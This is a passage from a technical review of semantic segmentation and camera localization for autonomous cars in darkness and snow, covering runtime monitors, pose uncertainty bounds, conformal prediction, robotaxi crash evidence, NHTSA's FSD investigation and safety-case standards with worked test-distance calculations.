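| Night | 60% | False alarm | 55% | Correct alarm |
| Snowy verge | 60% | False alarm | 70% | Missed failure |

The monitor works perfectly by day. On the snowy verge, more labels match at the wrong pose than at the true one, so the filter moves to the wrong pose and the monitor accepts it. The monitor would raise an alarm if the filter returned to the true pose.

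Some systems, such as *DeLS-3D* (2018), tie pose and labels together even more closely. *DeLS-3D* uses the estimated pose to predict labels from a map, guides the segmenter with them, and uses semantic information to improve the pose. This improved both segmentation and pose estimation in its tests. But a wrong pose can pull the labels toward what the map shows at the wrong place, which hides the disagreement a monitor would look for.

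*Coarse-to-fine Semantic Localization with HD Map for Autonomous Driving in Structural Scenes* (2021) describes simpler checks in a working system that was tested on about 30 km of elevated road in Shanghai. The software matches lane markings, signs and poles to a map. It reports a localization failure if the car leaves the mapped area, if the pose calculation fails too often, or if other vehicles block the view for too many images in a row. None of these rules detects a wrong pose that fits the map well, which is the most dangerous kind of error, so they can't provide a detection rate for it.

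The monitor needs a pose from another source, such as lidar or satellite positioning, to avoid checking the labels against a pose calculated from those same labels. Calculating the pose from some labels and using the rest for the check is a weaker remedy, because errors in both groups may have the same cause.

### Checking the camera against other sensors

Lidar measures distances, not classes, so a monitor can't compare lidar data directly with the segmenter's labels. *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) instead uses a network that estimates both labels and depth from the same image. The software compares the estimated depth with lidar and uses the size of the error to predict the mIoU. For a segmenter with an actual mIoU of 39.4%, the predictions were off by 5.3 percentage points, or by 3.0 points when the software combined several images, which added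 some delay.

Such a monitor could detect a general decline but would often be wrong about images near the alarm threshold. It might also miss a snowy verge labelled as road, because a wrong class doesn't necessarily make the depth wrong.

Comparing several position estimates checks the car's pose rather than the labels. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) analyses a car that combines GPS, lidar matched to a map, and visual odometry, which measures motion between camera images. If two estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, and a third can help identify which. Radar can also provide an estimate, and it works without daylight.

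Wheel odometry is best at exposing sudden errors. A car at 50 km/h moves 0.93 m between images at 15 images per second, so a camera pose that jumps 3 m from one image to the next is clearly wrong. An error that grows by a centimetre per image passes this test, but it reaches 0.29 m, Ford's limit for sideways error on local streets, in about two seconds.

### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose the segmenter fails on 1,000 of 100,000 night images. A monitor that misses 5% of these failures leaves 50 undetected. But if engineers measured that 5% by day and darkness makes the monitor miss half the failures, 500 go undetected.

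Adding a second monitor helps less than the daytime figures suggest. If each monitor independently misses 5% of failures, both miss 0.25%, which leaves 2.5 images in 100,000 with undetected failures. If darkness makes each monitor miss half of the failures, at least 250 such images are likely to remain even if the misses are otherwise independent, and 500 if both monitors miss the same failures.

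*Lost in Fog* (2026) measured such a decline in a different kind of driving system, one that plans a path and explains its decisions in words. A monitor compared the explanations for a clean image and a degraded one, and treated a change as a sign that the planned path had gone wrong. Under severe image noise, it detected only 63.3% of the failures, with a false-alarm rate of 27.1%. The path deteriorated while the explanation remained coherent. The test also needed a clean copy of each image, which a car on the road doesn't have.

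Monitors based on confidence scores, ensembles or detection of unfamiliar images all use the same camera as the segmenter, so glare or blur can degrade both at once. Darkness does not impair lidar as it does a camera, but a lidar-based check can rely on the same map as the camera, and snowbanks can make that map obsolete. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the monitor misses the segmenter's actual failures in each condition. Multiplying the segmenter's failure rate by a separately measured miss rate for the monitor would assume that the two fail independently.

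### Uncertainty in the pose

For localization, pose error matters more than the number of wrong labels. In a 2025 experiment on Ithaca365, Wu and Campbell tried to predict this error for each image. Their system uses SuperGlue to match SuperPoint features between the query image and stored photographs, and takes the GPS position of the photograph with the most matches as its position estimate. A segmenter then assigns a class to both points in each match.

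A small network receives seven numbers per match: the pixel coordinates in both images, the matching score, and one learned number for each of the two classes. The class numbers let it distinguish matches on a building from matches on the car in front, which reveal little about the place. The network outputs a mixture of three Gaussians centred on the position estimate, with separate spreads along and across the road. It is trained to give the actual error a high probability.

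Wu and Campbell then used these predictions in two filters that combine position estimates over time. One reduces the mixture to a single Gaussian, and the other keeps the mixture. Wu and Campbell compared the results with an earlier method that estimates uncertainty from the number of matches and needs a separate model for each drive.

| | Sun | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error before filtering | 2.7 m | 25.6 m | 5.9 m |
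| Mean error, earlier method | 0.81 m | 14.2 m | 1.75 m |
| Mean error, new method, single Gaussian | 0.60 m | 2.76 m | 0.87 m |
| Mean error, new method, mixture | 0.73 m | 8.81 m | 1.60 m |
| Errors within the 99.7% bound, earlier method | 94.0% | 86.8% | 92.1% |
| Errors within the 99.7% bound, new method, single Gaussian | 85.8% | 94.7% | 81.8% |
| Errors within the 99.7% bound, new method, mixture | 94.2% | 97.7% | 92.3% |

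The largest gain was at night, when the better uncertainty estimates reduced the mean error from 14.2 m to 2.76 m. The bounds were too narrow in all conditions, including sunshine. A 99.7% bound should fail 0.3% of the time, but with the new method it failed 2.3% to 5.3% of the time at night and 7.7% to 18.2% in snow. The more accurate filter had less reliable bounds than the other one. One likely reason is that successive images often share the same error, but the filter treats each image as new evidence.

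The experiment also tested whether predicted motion can be used to detect bad position estimates. A filter predicted the car's position using a constant speed and turning rate, and rejected any estimate too far from the prediction. With the earlier method and a threshold meant to reject 1% of valid estimates, it rejected 25.2% at night, and the mean error rose from 14 m to 114 m. Once the filter has drifted but its estimated uncertainty stays low, it rejects the correct estimates that could reduce its error.

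The new method was more stable at that threshold, where the single-Gaussian filter rejected 1.2% of the night estimates and had a mean error of 3.1 m. At a threshold of 2.5%, the same filter rejected 32.2% of the night estimates and had a mean error of 172 m. A monitor that discards data can therefore cause a larger failure than the one it was meant to prevent. Measuring motion with wheel or inertial sensors might have made the check more reliable.

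All the training and test drives followed the same route, and the training covered the test conditions, so the results don't show whether the bounds would hold in another city or in unfamiliar conditions. The method predicts errors in position but not in heading. Wu and Campbell did not test a version without class labels, so it is unknown how much the semantic cues contribute. Night and snow can also degrade the segmenter that produces those cues.

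### Protection levels

Aviation and satellite navigation use the term integrity for how far a user can trust a position. The receiver computes a protection level, a bound that the true error may exceed only with a stated small probability:

*P*(error > protection level) ≤ permitted risk.

The system compares this bound, called the protection level, with the alert limit, which is the largest error the task allows, such as Ford's 0.29 m. If the protection level is larger, the system declares the position unusable. The dangerous case is when the error exceeds the alert limit but the protection level is below it.

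Suppose the sideways error follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the permitted risk is one in 100 million for each estimate. The protection level is then 5.73 standard deviations, or 28.7 cm, just within the limit. This bound depends on the accuracy of the error model. If the standard deviation doubles at night and the software doesn't detect the change, the error exceeds 28.7 cm about once in 240 estimates.

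Satellite receivers can check a suspect satellite by recomputing the position without it and comparing the solutions. Similar methods exist for camera and lidar systems that match separate landmarks to a map. *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021) points out that these methods don't carry over directly to networks that learn the overall relation between image and map, since there may be no separate measurements to leave out. It proposes deriving the protection level by combining a network's estimates with robust statistics and integrity monitoring.

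The Ithaca365 test drives, like the localization benchmarks, are far too short to confirm a risk of one in 100 million. Claims of such a low risk therefore depend on assumptions about rare errors, and Wu and Campbell's bounds already failed at the 99.7% level.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides a bound without assuming a Gaussian or any other error distribution. Engineers collect *n* calibration images with known poses, calculate the error of each estimate, and sort the errors by size. For a permitted risk α, the bound is the error at position

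*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 images and a risk of 1%, it is the 990th smallest error. If the new image comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the bound at most 1% of the time.

This argument requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A night image after 999 daytime images breaks this condition. If the daytime bound is 0.5 m and a fifth of night errors exceed it, the actual risk at night is 20%, regardless of the risk level set during calibration.

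Including night images in the calibration set helps only partly, because the guarantee applies to the average risk across all images. If 10% of the images were taken at night and all the excessive errors occur in them, a 1% risk overall means a 10% risk at night. A separate bound for each condition avoids this, but it requires enough calibration images for each condition and a reliable way to tell which condition applies.

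Experiments confirm that the guarantee fails under domain shift. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) calibrated image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on several altered collections. On all of these collections, the predicted sets contained the correct answer less often than the target rate. *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation* (2026) found that camera poses estimated from body-worn video needed a bound that adapts to the circumstances.

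One remedy gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the current conditions. *SAFEVPR* (2026), which checks whether two images show the same place, found that under severe changes the weight concentrated on a few images and the weighted method rejected almost every match. Other methods adjust the bound after each observed error, but a car locating itself can't measure its true error. According to *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023), these methods guarantee the target failure rate only over the long run, so failures could still cluster on one snowy road.

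Very small risks are impractical to guarantee even when the conditions match. Because the position *k* can't exceed *n*, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration images. A risk of one in 100 million per estimate would require 99,999,999 images, all with known poses and taken in the conditions in which the car will drive.

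## Evidence from vehicles on the road

Robotaxis have driven millions of miles, many of them at night, which is far more than any localization benchmark covers. But their records describe the performance of the whole vehicle. A robotaxi may get through a snowy street by using lidar to locate itself, or hit something even though its position estimate was exact. Most published evidence therefore concerns the detection of other road users or the monitoring of the cameras. Little of it concerns localization, and none of it compares class labels with local features.

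### Tesla's robotaxis after dark

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras without lidar or radar, so their night record is especially relevant. Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that the service in Austin, Texas, began in June 2025, running from 6 a.m. to midnight. Tesla later made the closing time earlier, at 10 p.m. On 3 October 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced an extension to 11 p.m. and named the main remaining problem at night: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark."

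This is a problem of object detection rather than localization, since a car can know its pose to the centimetre and still fail to detect a kitten. Segmentation benchmarks that use the 19 Cityscapes classes, such as ACDC, don't measure how well a car recognizes animals, because none of those classes covers them.

Musk's explanation is weak evidence about the cameras. OKDIARIO's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00* (2026) points out that he gave no figures, mentioned no actual collisions and did not make clear whether the closing time depended on solving the problem. Tangermann's *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night* (2026) adds that the sun was setting in Austin just after 7 p.m., so the streets were no darker at 11 than at 10. Fleet size may have mattered more, since TecnoAndroid's *Tesla Cybercab ad Austin* attributes the extension to the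 arrival of more than 100 new Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat robotaxis. It also reports a further extension to midnight.

Tesla has since lifted the limit, announcing round-the-clock service in all its robotaxi cities on 11 November, Texas time. There are eight of these cities, in Texas and Florida, according to Tesla Mag's *Le Robotaxi de Tesla roule désormais 24 heures sur 24* (2026). In the announcement, Tesla did not say how many cars drive at night, or whether they all do so without an employee on board. In Dallas, the cars have operated around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat since that date, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Tesla evidently considers the risk at night acceptable, but the longer hours don't show how often the cameras miss a small animal.

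### Crash counts by light and weather

According to company figures reported in TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), Tesla's cars drove 3.1 million driverless miles from 22 January to 18 October 2026, including 862,000 at night and 113,000 in rain. Tesla counted no injuries and estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance, or one per 342,000 miles.

The table applies that human rate to each condition, on the assumption that crashes occur independently and that the rate is the same in all conditions.

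| | Driverless miles | Injury crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of having none at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 3.11 million | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Night | 862,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| Rain | 113,000 | 0.33 | 72% |

The overall result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have an 8% chance of the same result at night. In rain, such a fleet would probably also have had no injury crashes. People crash more often per mile in the dark and in the wet, so the true expected numbers for those rows are probably somewhat higher.

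The comparison also depends on Tesla's choice of roads. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) notes that none of the 43 robotaxi incidents reported to the US government happened on a highway, and that the median speed beforehand was 1 mph. The injury-free total leaves out miles driven with a safety monitor on board. All the miles come from Texas and Florida, so they provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

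A larger study found a possible weakness at dawn and dusk. *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automation or driver assistance to about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Vehicles with automated driving systems did better in most situations, but their odds of a crash at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times those of human-driven vehicles.

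This design compares crashes with other crashes, not with miles driven, so a difference in when the two groups drive can distort the result. Suppose that robotaxis and human drivers have the same crash rate per mile at all hours, but robotaxis drive 20% of their miles at dawn and dusk and human drivers only 5%. The odds that a robotaxi crash falls in those hours are 0.20/0.80, against 0.05/0.95 for a human driver's crash. The odds ratio is 4.75, although the robotaxis are no more dangerous at dawn or dusk. Dawn and dusk are also short, so few crashes fall within them and the estimate is imprecise.

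### The investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system for privately owned cars that a human driver has to supervise. Like Tesla's robotaxis, FSD depends entirely on cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras are degraded.

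NHTSA opened a preliminary inquiry in October 2024 after four reported crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency upgraded the inquiry in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek (2026). The analysis concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related.

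The alleged defect is in the runtime monitor. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes resemble the cases described earlier in which perception and the monitor fail together.

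Tesla began developing an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. According to NHTSA's summary of the preliminary inquiry, Tesla judged that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Nine crashes can't establish how often the monitor fails, because the documents don't state how often it worked. NHTSA also believes that there may have been under-reporting, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

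*Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA's letter to Tesla dated 2 July, requests many of the missing figures, including monthly mileage in each driving mode and, for two versions of the monitor, the alarm threshold and the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. NHTSA could use these counts to calculate detection and false-alarm rates. It also asks how many training images showed fog, glare or dust, and how long the system took to recognize each obstruction and alert the driver.

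NHTSA also asks which updates reduced false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether those updates caused more failures to go undetected. Another question is why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, since drivers could miss a less noticeable warning even if the system detects the problem in time.

The investigation provides less evidence about ordinary darkness. The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, giving glare, fog and airborne dust as examples, and a footnote names headlights as a way to clear darkness. A night crash could still fall within the definition if, for instance, oncoming headlights dazzled the cameras.

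Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those about individual crashes and false detections. The investigation was still open when Potter wrote about it in October.

### Waymo in snow and storms

Waymo, Tesla's main American competitor, combines 13 cameras with four lidar units and six radars in its newest system. Waymo's record therefore can't show how well a car would drive with cameras alone.

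Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes the company's preparations for winter. The cars have heated, self-cleaning sensors, and Waymo states that its software can distinguish between snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. The car then adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking to the available grip. The account does not give the accuracy of this classification or explain how the car finds its position when snow covers the kerbs.

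Waymo reported "tens of thousands" of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Those miles are useful for training but too few to establish a low crash rate. Even 99,000 miles without an injury crash would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one per 33,000 miles, about ten times Tesla's estimate for human drivers.

Waymo continued testing in the winter of 2025–26 and released footage from six places (Hunt, 2026). The video from Philadelphia, where the tests had a driver on board, shows a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow. Conditions were harder in New York, Denver and Detroit. The company said its cars could already identify and drive around snowbanks, but that it was still improving the choice of drop-off points. Footage that a company selects can show that its cars sometimes manage in snow, but not how often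 they fail.

Denver is the first real test of Waymo's driverless taxi service in a snowy city. Waymo opened the service to the public there in September 2026 and had more than 100 driverless taxis on the streets by early December, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026). However, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that in late November the company was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions. Its licence to carry passengers in Denver therefore does not show that its cars already carry them through snowstorms.

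Denver's early record is good but short. Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* quotes a police lieutenant who counted four minor crashes, none of them Waymo's fault. In September, one of the cars also drove through a pedestrian-only farmers market without crashing. A city official said the car had mistaken a moved road-closure sign for the edge of the road, which is an error in interpreting the scene that occurred without darkness or snow.

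Waymo also stops driving when conditions are too bad. In May it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because some had driven onto flooded roads in Texas, and it tightened its weather limits. In November it halted the service for a day after several of its taxis stalled in heavy rain in San Francisco, and the following week it paused again before more storms arrived.

Such limits can prevent crashes, but they also keep the hardest conditions out of the crash data. Suppose that human and automated drivers both have one crash per million miles in good weather and ten per million in storms, and that people drive 5% of their miles in storms. People then have 1.45 crashes per million miles overall. A fleet that parks during storms has 1.00, which is 31% lower, although it drives no better in any weather. Changing the roads a fleet uses can have a similar effect. In November 2026 Waymo suspended freeway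 driving in all states, so its crash rates before and after that month cover different kinds of driving.

### A year in a subarctic forest

Field robots provide more direct evidence about localization, because researchers can test the localization software on its own. In *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) analysed 64 km of driving by a robot with cameras, lidar and radar. The group, which also worked on the FoMo dataset, compared nine methods of tracking motion, building maps and localizing. Over a year, temperatures at the site vary by more than 60 °C and up to six metres of snow falls.

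In one set of tests, the group used two lidar methods, two camera methods and one radar method to locate the robot in a map from another season. The lidar methods completed their runs, while the camera and radar methods often failed because too few features matched. They could also fail this way when the map and the drive came from the same season, so seasonal change was not the only cause. The methods were also more fragile in scenes where many places look alike.

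A vehicle can complete a run even if its position estimate is inaccurate along the way. In the earlier FoMo tests, a lidar system drifted badly once the snowbanks in its map were gone. Lidar was more dependable than cameras across the seasons, but it did not make an old map safe to use.

Several of the systems in the motion-tracking tests used SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), which builds a map while the robot drives and locates the robot in it. The more complex systems were only slightly more accurate than a baseline that relied on the robot's internal motion sensors, and they failed much more easily. Seasonal changes particularly affected the camera-based systems. Snow reflects far more light than its surroundings, so automatic exposure can fail. Deep snow also raises and tilts the robot, so the camera views the same place from a different height and angle.

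Much of this applies less to city streets. Boxan and colleagues point out that ploughs and road crews remove snow and leaves, street lamps provide light, and buildings keep their shape all year. In cities, most differences between drives come from cars, pedestrians and construction sites. The camera failures in the forest are therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in central Denver. They are more relevant to unlit rural roads through woodland, especially before a plough has cleared them.

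The experiment compared sensors and methods, so it doesn't show whether class labels would have helped the cameras. The broad Cityscapes classes would probably have added little, as they did on the forest roads where Stenborg and colleagues' filter struggled.

### Tracing a crash to a component

Public crash records rarely contain enough detail to identify a perception or localization failure. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Flares and flashing lights surrounded the scene. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), investigators had not confirmed that the system was active or that poor visibility played any part.

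Companies can also withhold details of crashes. Of the eight Cybercab crashes that AutoGuide describes, four involved test cars with human drivers and Tesla's driver assistance switched on. Tesla withheld the written descriptions of all four as confidential business information. One of these crashes happened on a Philadelphia highway at about 10 p.m., at 53 mph, and the public does not know whether the software missed another car, misjudged the Cybercab's position or played no part.

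To attribute a crash to localization, investigators would need the car's estimated pose and independent evidence of where it was. To trace the error to segmentation, they would also need the camera images, the labels and a record of how the software used those labels. NHTSA has asked Tesla for video, vehicle logs and the planned path in each crash under investigation. Investigators could use these to find what FSD failed to detect, but they could identify a segmentation error only if Tesla's software assigns classes to pixels and the logs record those classes.

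Localization errors can also occur without causing a crash. A car whose camera localization is off by a metre may stay in its lane because lidar corrects the estimate or because the lane markings are visible. Millions of miles without an injury can therefore be evidence that the whole vehicle tolerates its errors on the roads and in the weather where it drives, but not that its camera localization was correct or that the car would still be safe if snow covered the markings and the other sensors became unreliable too.

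## Building a safety case when the segmenter can degrade

Miles driven without injury are evidence about the conditions a fleet has already met. Before a car drives on a snowy night, its developer needs an argument that it will be safe in those conditions too, even though its segmenter may fail. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. Because the environment is part of the claim, results from clear days support a safety case for snowy nights only if the developer can explain why they should apply.

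### The standards

Engineers have long analysed the hazards of broken parts, such as a loose camera cable. But a segmenter can label a snowy verge as road even when the camera works and the software runs as written. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from such functional insufficiencies.

An insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance. If a car maker adopted the Cityscapes classes unchanged, its specification might be insufficient because it would have no class for snow or animals. A network that has a class for terrain but hardly ever recognizes terrain under snow has insufficient performance. More training images can improve the performance but can't add a missing class.

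In ISO 21448's terms, darkness and snow are triggering conditions, meaning circumstances in which an insufficiency leads to a hazard. Developers have to look for these conditions, test the car in them and estimate the remaining risk from conditions they have not discovered. The 2022 edition is still current, although a revision had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, applies to AI in series-production road vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to support a safety claim. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover deep neural networks in detail, so the developer of a segmenter must still work out which labelling errors matter and how many are acceptable. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, 14 months after publishing it.

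UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that no human supervises the driving, so a developer can't count on a passenger to notice that the car has misjudged its position.

The University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021 as a method for building a safety case for a single learned component. Engineers first define the component's role and turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the component. They then justify the training data, the training, the tests and the way the component fits into the vehicle. Domain shift mainly affects the data requirements, which say that the data must be relevant to the operating conditions, complete, accurate and balanced. ACDC alone would not be complete enough, because it has no images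 of snowy nights.

### UN and EU rules in late 2026

A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human driver, and must keep monitoring it after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer therefore has considerable freedom in how it measures segmentation, but it must defend its choice.

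The rules consist of two instruments with different legal force. Countries have to bring Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory is expected to start adopting all or part of it, or explain why not. UN Regulation No. 185, which governs vehicle approval, is still a draft. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will enter into force in late January 2027 at the earliest. GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two planned rounds of amendments to both instruments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

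In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has applied since 2022 to fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. The vehicle must recognize the boundaries of its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate. These include rain, snow, time of day, light, fog and lane markings. The vehicle must also anticipate leaving this domain and stop safely when it reaches the boundary.

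The EU small-series scheme lets manufacturers register up to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting this cap, beginning with automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. European Parliament committees have also backed mutual recognition of national authorisations for automated vehicles, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*. The full Parliament was due to vote on its negotiating position in December 2026.

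Under the valet-parking rules, a car that appears to leave its permitted area only because of a temporary position error may continue once the system has confirmed that it is still inside. The opposite error, wrongly locating the car inside the area, is more dangerous because the system then has no signal to stop it.

### A limit on pose error

A hypothetical car drives on local streets at up to 50 km/h. It compares segmented camera images with a labelled map, and also has lidar, a satellite receiver, inertial sensors and wheel sensors. Its developer wants to show that the car can locate itself on a snowy night.

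The safety case can start from Ford's localization limits for local streets, which are errors of 0.29 m sideways and half a degree in heading. An error may exceed these limits undetected only about once in 100 million hours. The EU regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours for the whole automated driving system, so if every undetected localization failure were fatal, localization would account for a tenth of that limit.

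A limit on the average failure rate over all driving is too weak. If snowy nights make up 1% of driving hours, their failure rate could be up to 100 times the limit without pushing the average over it. The safety case therefore needs a separate limit for snowy nights. The EU definition of unreasonable risk supports this, because it compares the car with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. People also drive worse on snowy nights, which could justify a somewhat looser limit, but the developer would need crash data to show how much looser.

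### What the segmenter must deliver

The pose limit has to become a limit on segmentation errors. In the earlier example of an image 1,024 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, an outline displaced by *p* pixels at a distance *d* misplaces the object sideways by

*d* × *p* / 887,

where 887 is the camera's focal length in pixels. At 20 m, an error of 13 pixels corresponds to 0.29 m. If the car took its sideways position only from the road edge at that distance, the edge in the segmented image could be at most about 12 pixels out.

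Random errors are less serious than this suggests, because they average out. If 100 points along the edge have independent errors of typically 13 pixels, their mean is off by about 1.3 pixels, or 3 cm. But if snow shifts the whole edge by 13 pixels, the estimate moves by the full 29 cm. The requirement should therefore limit how far the whole edge shifts and for how long. A repeated error can quickly mislead the particle filter, as in the earlier example of the snowy verge.

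A minimum mIoU would not express this requirement. Suppose the road covers 100,000 pixels. One segmenter misses 5,000 pixels scattered across the road surface, which gives an IoU of 95.0%. A second finds the whole road but adds a 5,000-pixel strip of snowy verge, which gives 95.2%. If the strip is 20 pixels wide at 20 m, the detected road edge there moves by 45 cm. The second segmenter is therefore more dangerous for localization despite its higher score. Larsson and colleagues' night tests in Oxford also suggested that better labelling does not always improve localization.

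To measure how labelling errors affect the pose, engineers can take recorded drives with accurate reference poses, shift the labelled road edge by known amounts and run the localization software on the altered labels. This shows how large a shift the system tolerates and how much the other sensors help. Artificial errors may differ from real ones, so engineers also have to compare pose errors with the labels the segmenter produced on snowy nights. They can still use mIoU as a quick check for a general decline in segmentation quality after an update.

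### Testing on snowy nights

Good results at night and good results in snow do not show that a segmenter will work on a snowy night, when headlights light up the falling flakes and a white verge can look much like a white road under a street lamp.

The developer therefore has to record data on snowy nights and obtain reference poses that do not depend on the camera's labels. Matching lidar to a summer map would give poor reference poses where snowbanks have changed the street. A precise satellite receiver combined with inertial sensors does not rely on a map, but tall buildings can block or reflect the satellite signals.

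The recordings may still miss the worst nights. Suppose that on 5% of snowy nights, wet snow sticks to the lens and makes the segmenter fail. The probability that 20 randomly chosen snowy nights include none of these is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Driving further on the same 20 nights would not reduce that probability. The developer would need to record on 59 nights for a 95% chance of including at least one.

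The developer can define the car's operating limits by quantities it has tested, such as snowfall rate, snow depth and light level. A night when conditions exceed the tested range is then outside the car's operational design domain, even if nobody knows whether the segmenter would fail. These limits don't protect against a cause that nobody measures, such as an unusual kind of slush, so the developer also has to keep looking for failures in service.

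### How far the car has to drive

The 3/*n* rule used earlier for images also applies to distance. If each kilometre has an independent probability *p* of failure, the chance of driving *n* kilometres without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

To show that it fails less than once per 10,000 km on snowy nights, a car must drive about 30,000 km in those conditions without failing. If snowy nights make up 1% of driving, a fleet would need about 3 million km of ordinary driving to cover that distance. Any failure during the test increases the distance required.

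| Failures during the test | Snowy-night distance needed | Ordinary driving needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 km | 3.0 million km |
| 1 | 47,400 km | 4.7 million km |
| 2 | 63,000 km | 6.3 million km |

A developer can avoid most of this driving by sending cars out only when it snows. Ten cars driving six hours a night at an average of 40 km/h would cover 30,000 km in 13 nights. But kilometres from the same night are not independent, and 13 nights are far fewer than the 59 in the example above. Spreading the distance over 59 nights in several cities would be better, and would take only two or three cars each night.

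Even then, one failure per 10,000 km is one per 250 hours at that speed, which is far above Ford's limit. To show fewer than one failure in 100 million hours, the cars would have to drive 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,500 cars, the number the EU allows a manufacturer to register per type in a year, would need about 55 years to do this if each car drove ten hours a day. To show that it met the indicative EU limit on deaths, the same fleet would have to drive for about five and a half years without a fatal crash. Showing the same death rate for snowy nights alone would take about 550 years of ordinary driving.

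In principle, the count also starts again whenever the developer changes the segmenter. Localization has an advantage because developers can run new software on old recordings. The European Commission's regulation calls this open-loop testing, because the recorded scene does not react to the software. At 15 images per second, driving 30,000 km at 40 km/h produces about 40 million images. A computer that processes 93 images per second, as LiDSeg did, could segment them in five days. But if developers keep adjusting the network until it does well on these recordings, the test becomes too easy. AMLAS therefore keeps the verification data separate from the data that developers use. A new camera would also make some recordings obsolete.

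### Combining the segmenter with other checks

Since direct testing can't establish a very low failure rate, the safety case has to combine several weaker claims. Suppose that on snowy nights, segmentation errors push the camera's pose beyond the limit once every ten hours. The monitor misses 5% of these failures, and a comparison with the other sensors misses one in 1,000 of those that the monitor missed. If the misses were independent, one failure would go undetected every 200,000 hours. That rate is 500 times Ford's limit, so the design would have to improve to support the original claim.

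The calculation also assumes that nothing defeats the segmenter and both checks at once. If a fraction β of the segmentation failures has such a common cause, the rate of undetected failures per hour is

0.1 × [β + (1 − β) × 0.05 × 0.001].

| Failures with a common cause (β) | Undetected failures on snowy nights |
|---|---|
| None | One in 200,000 hours |
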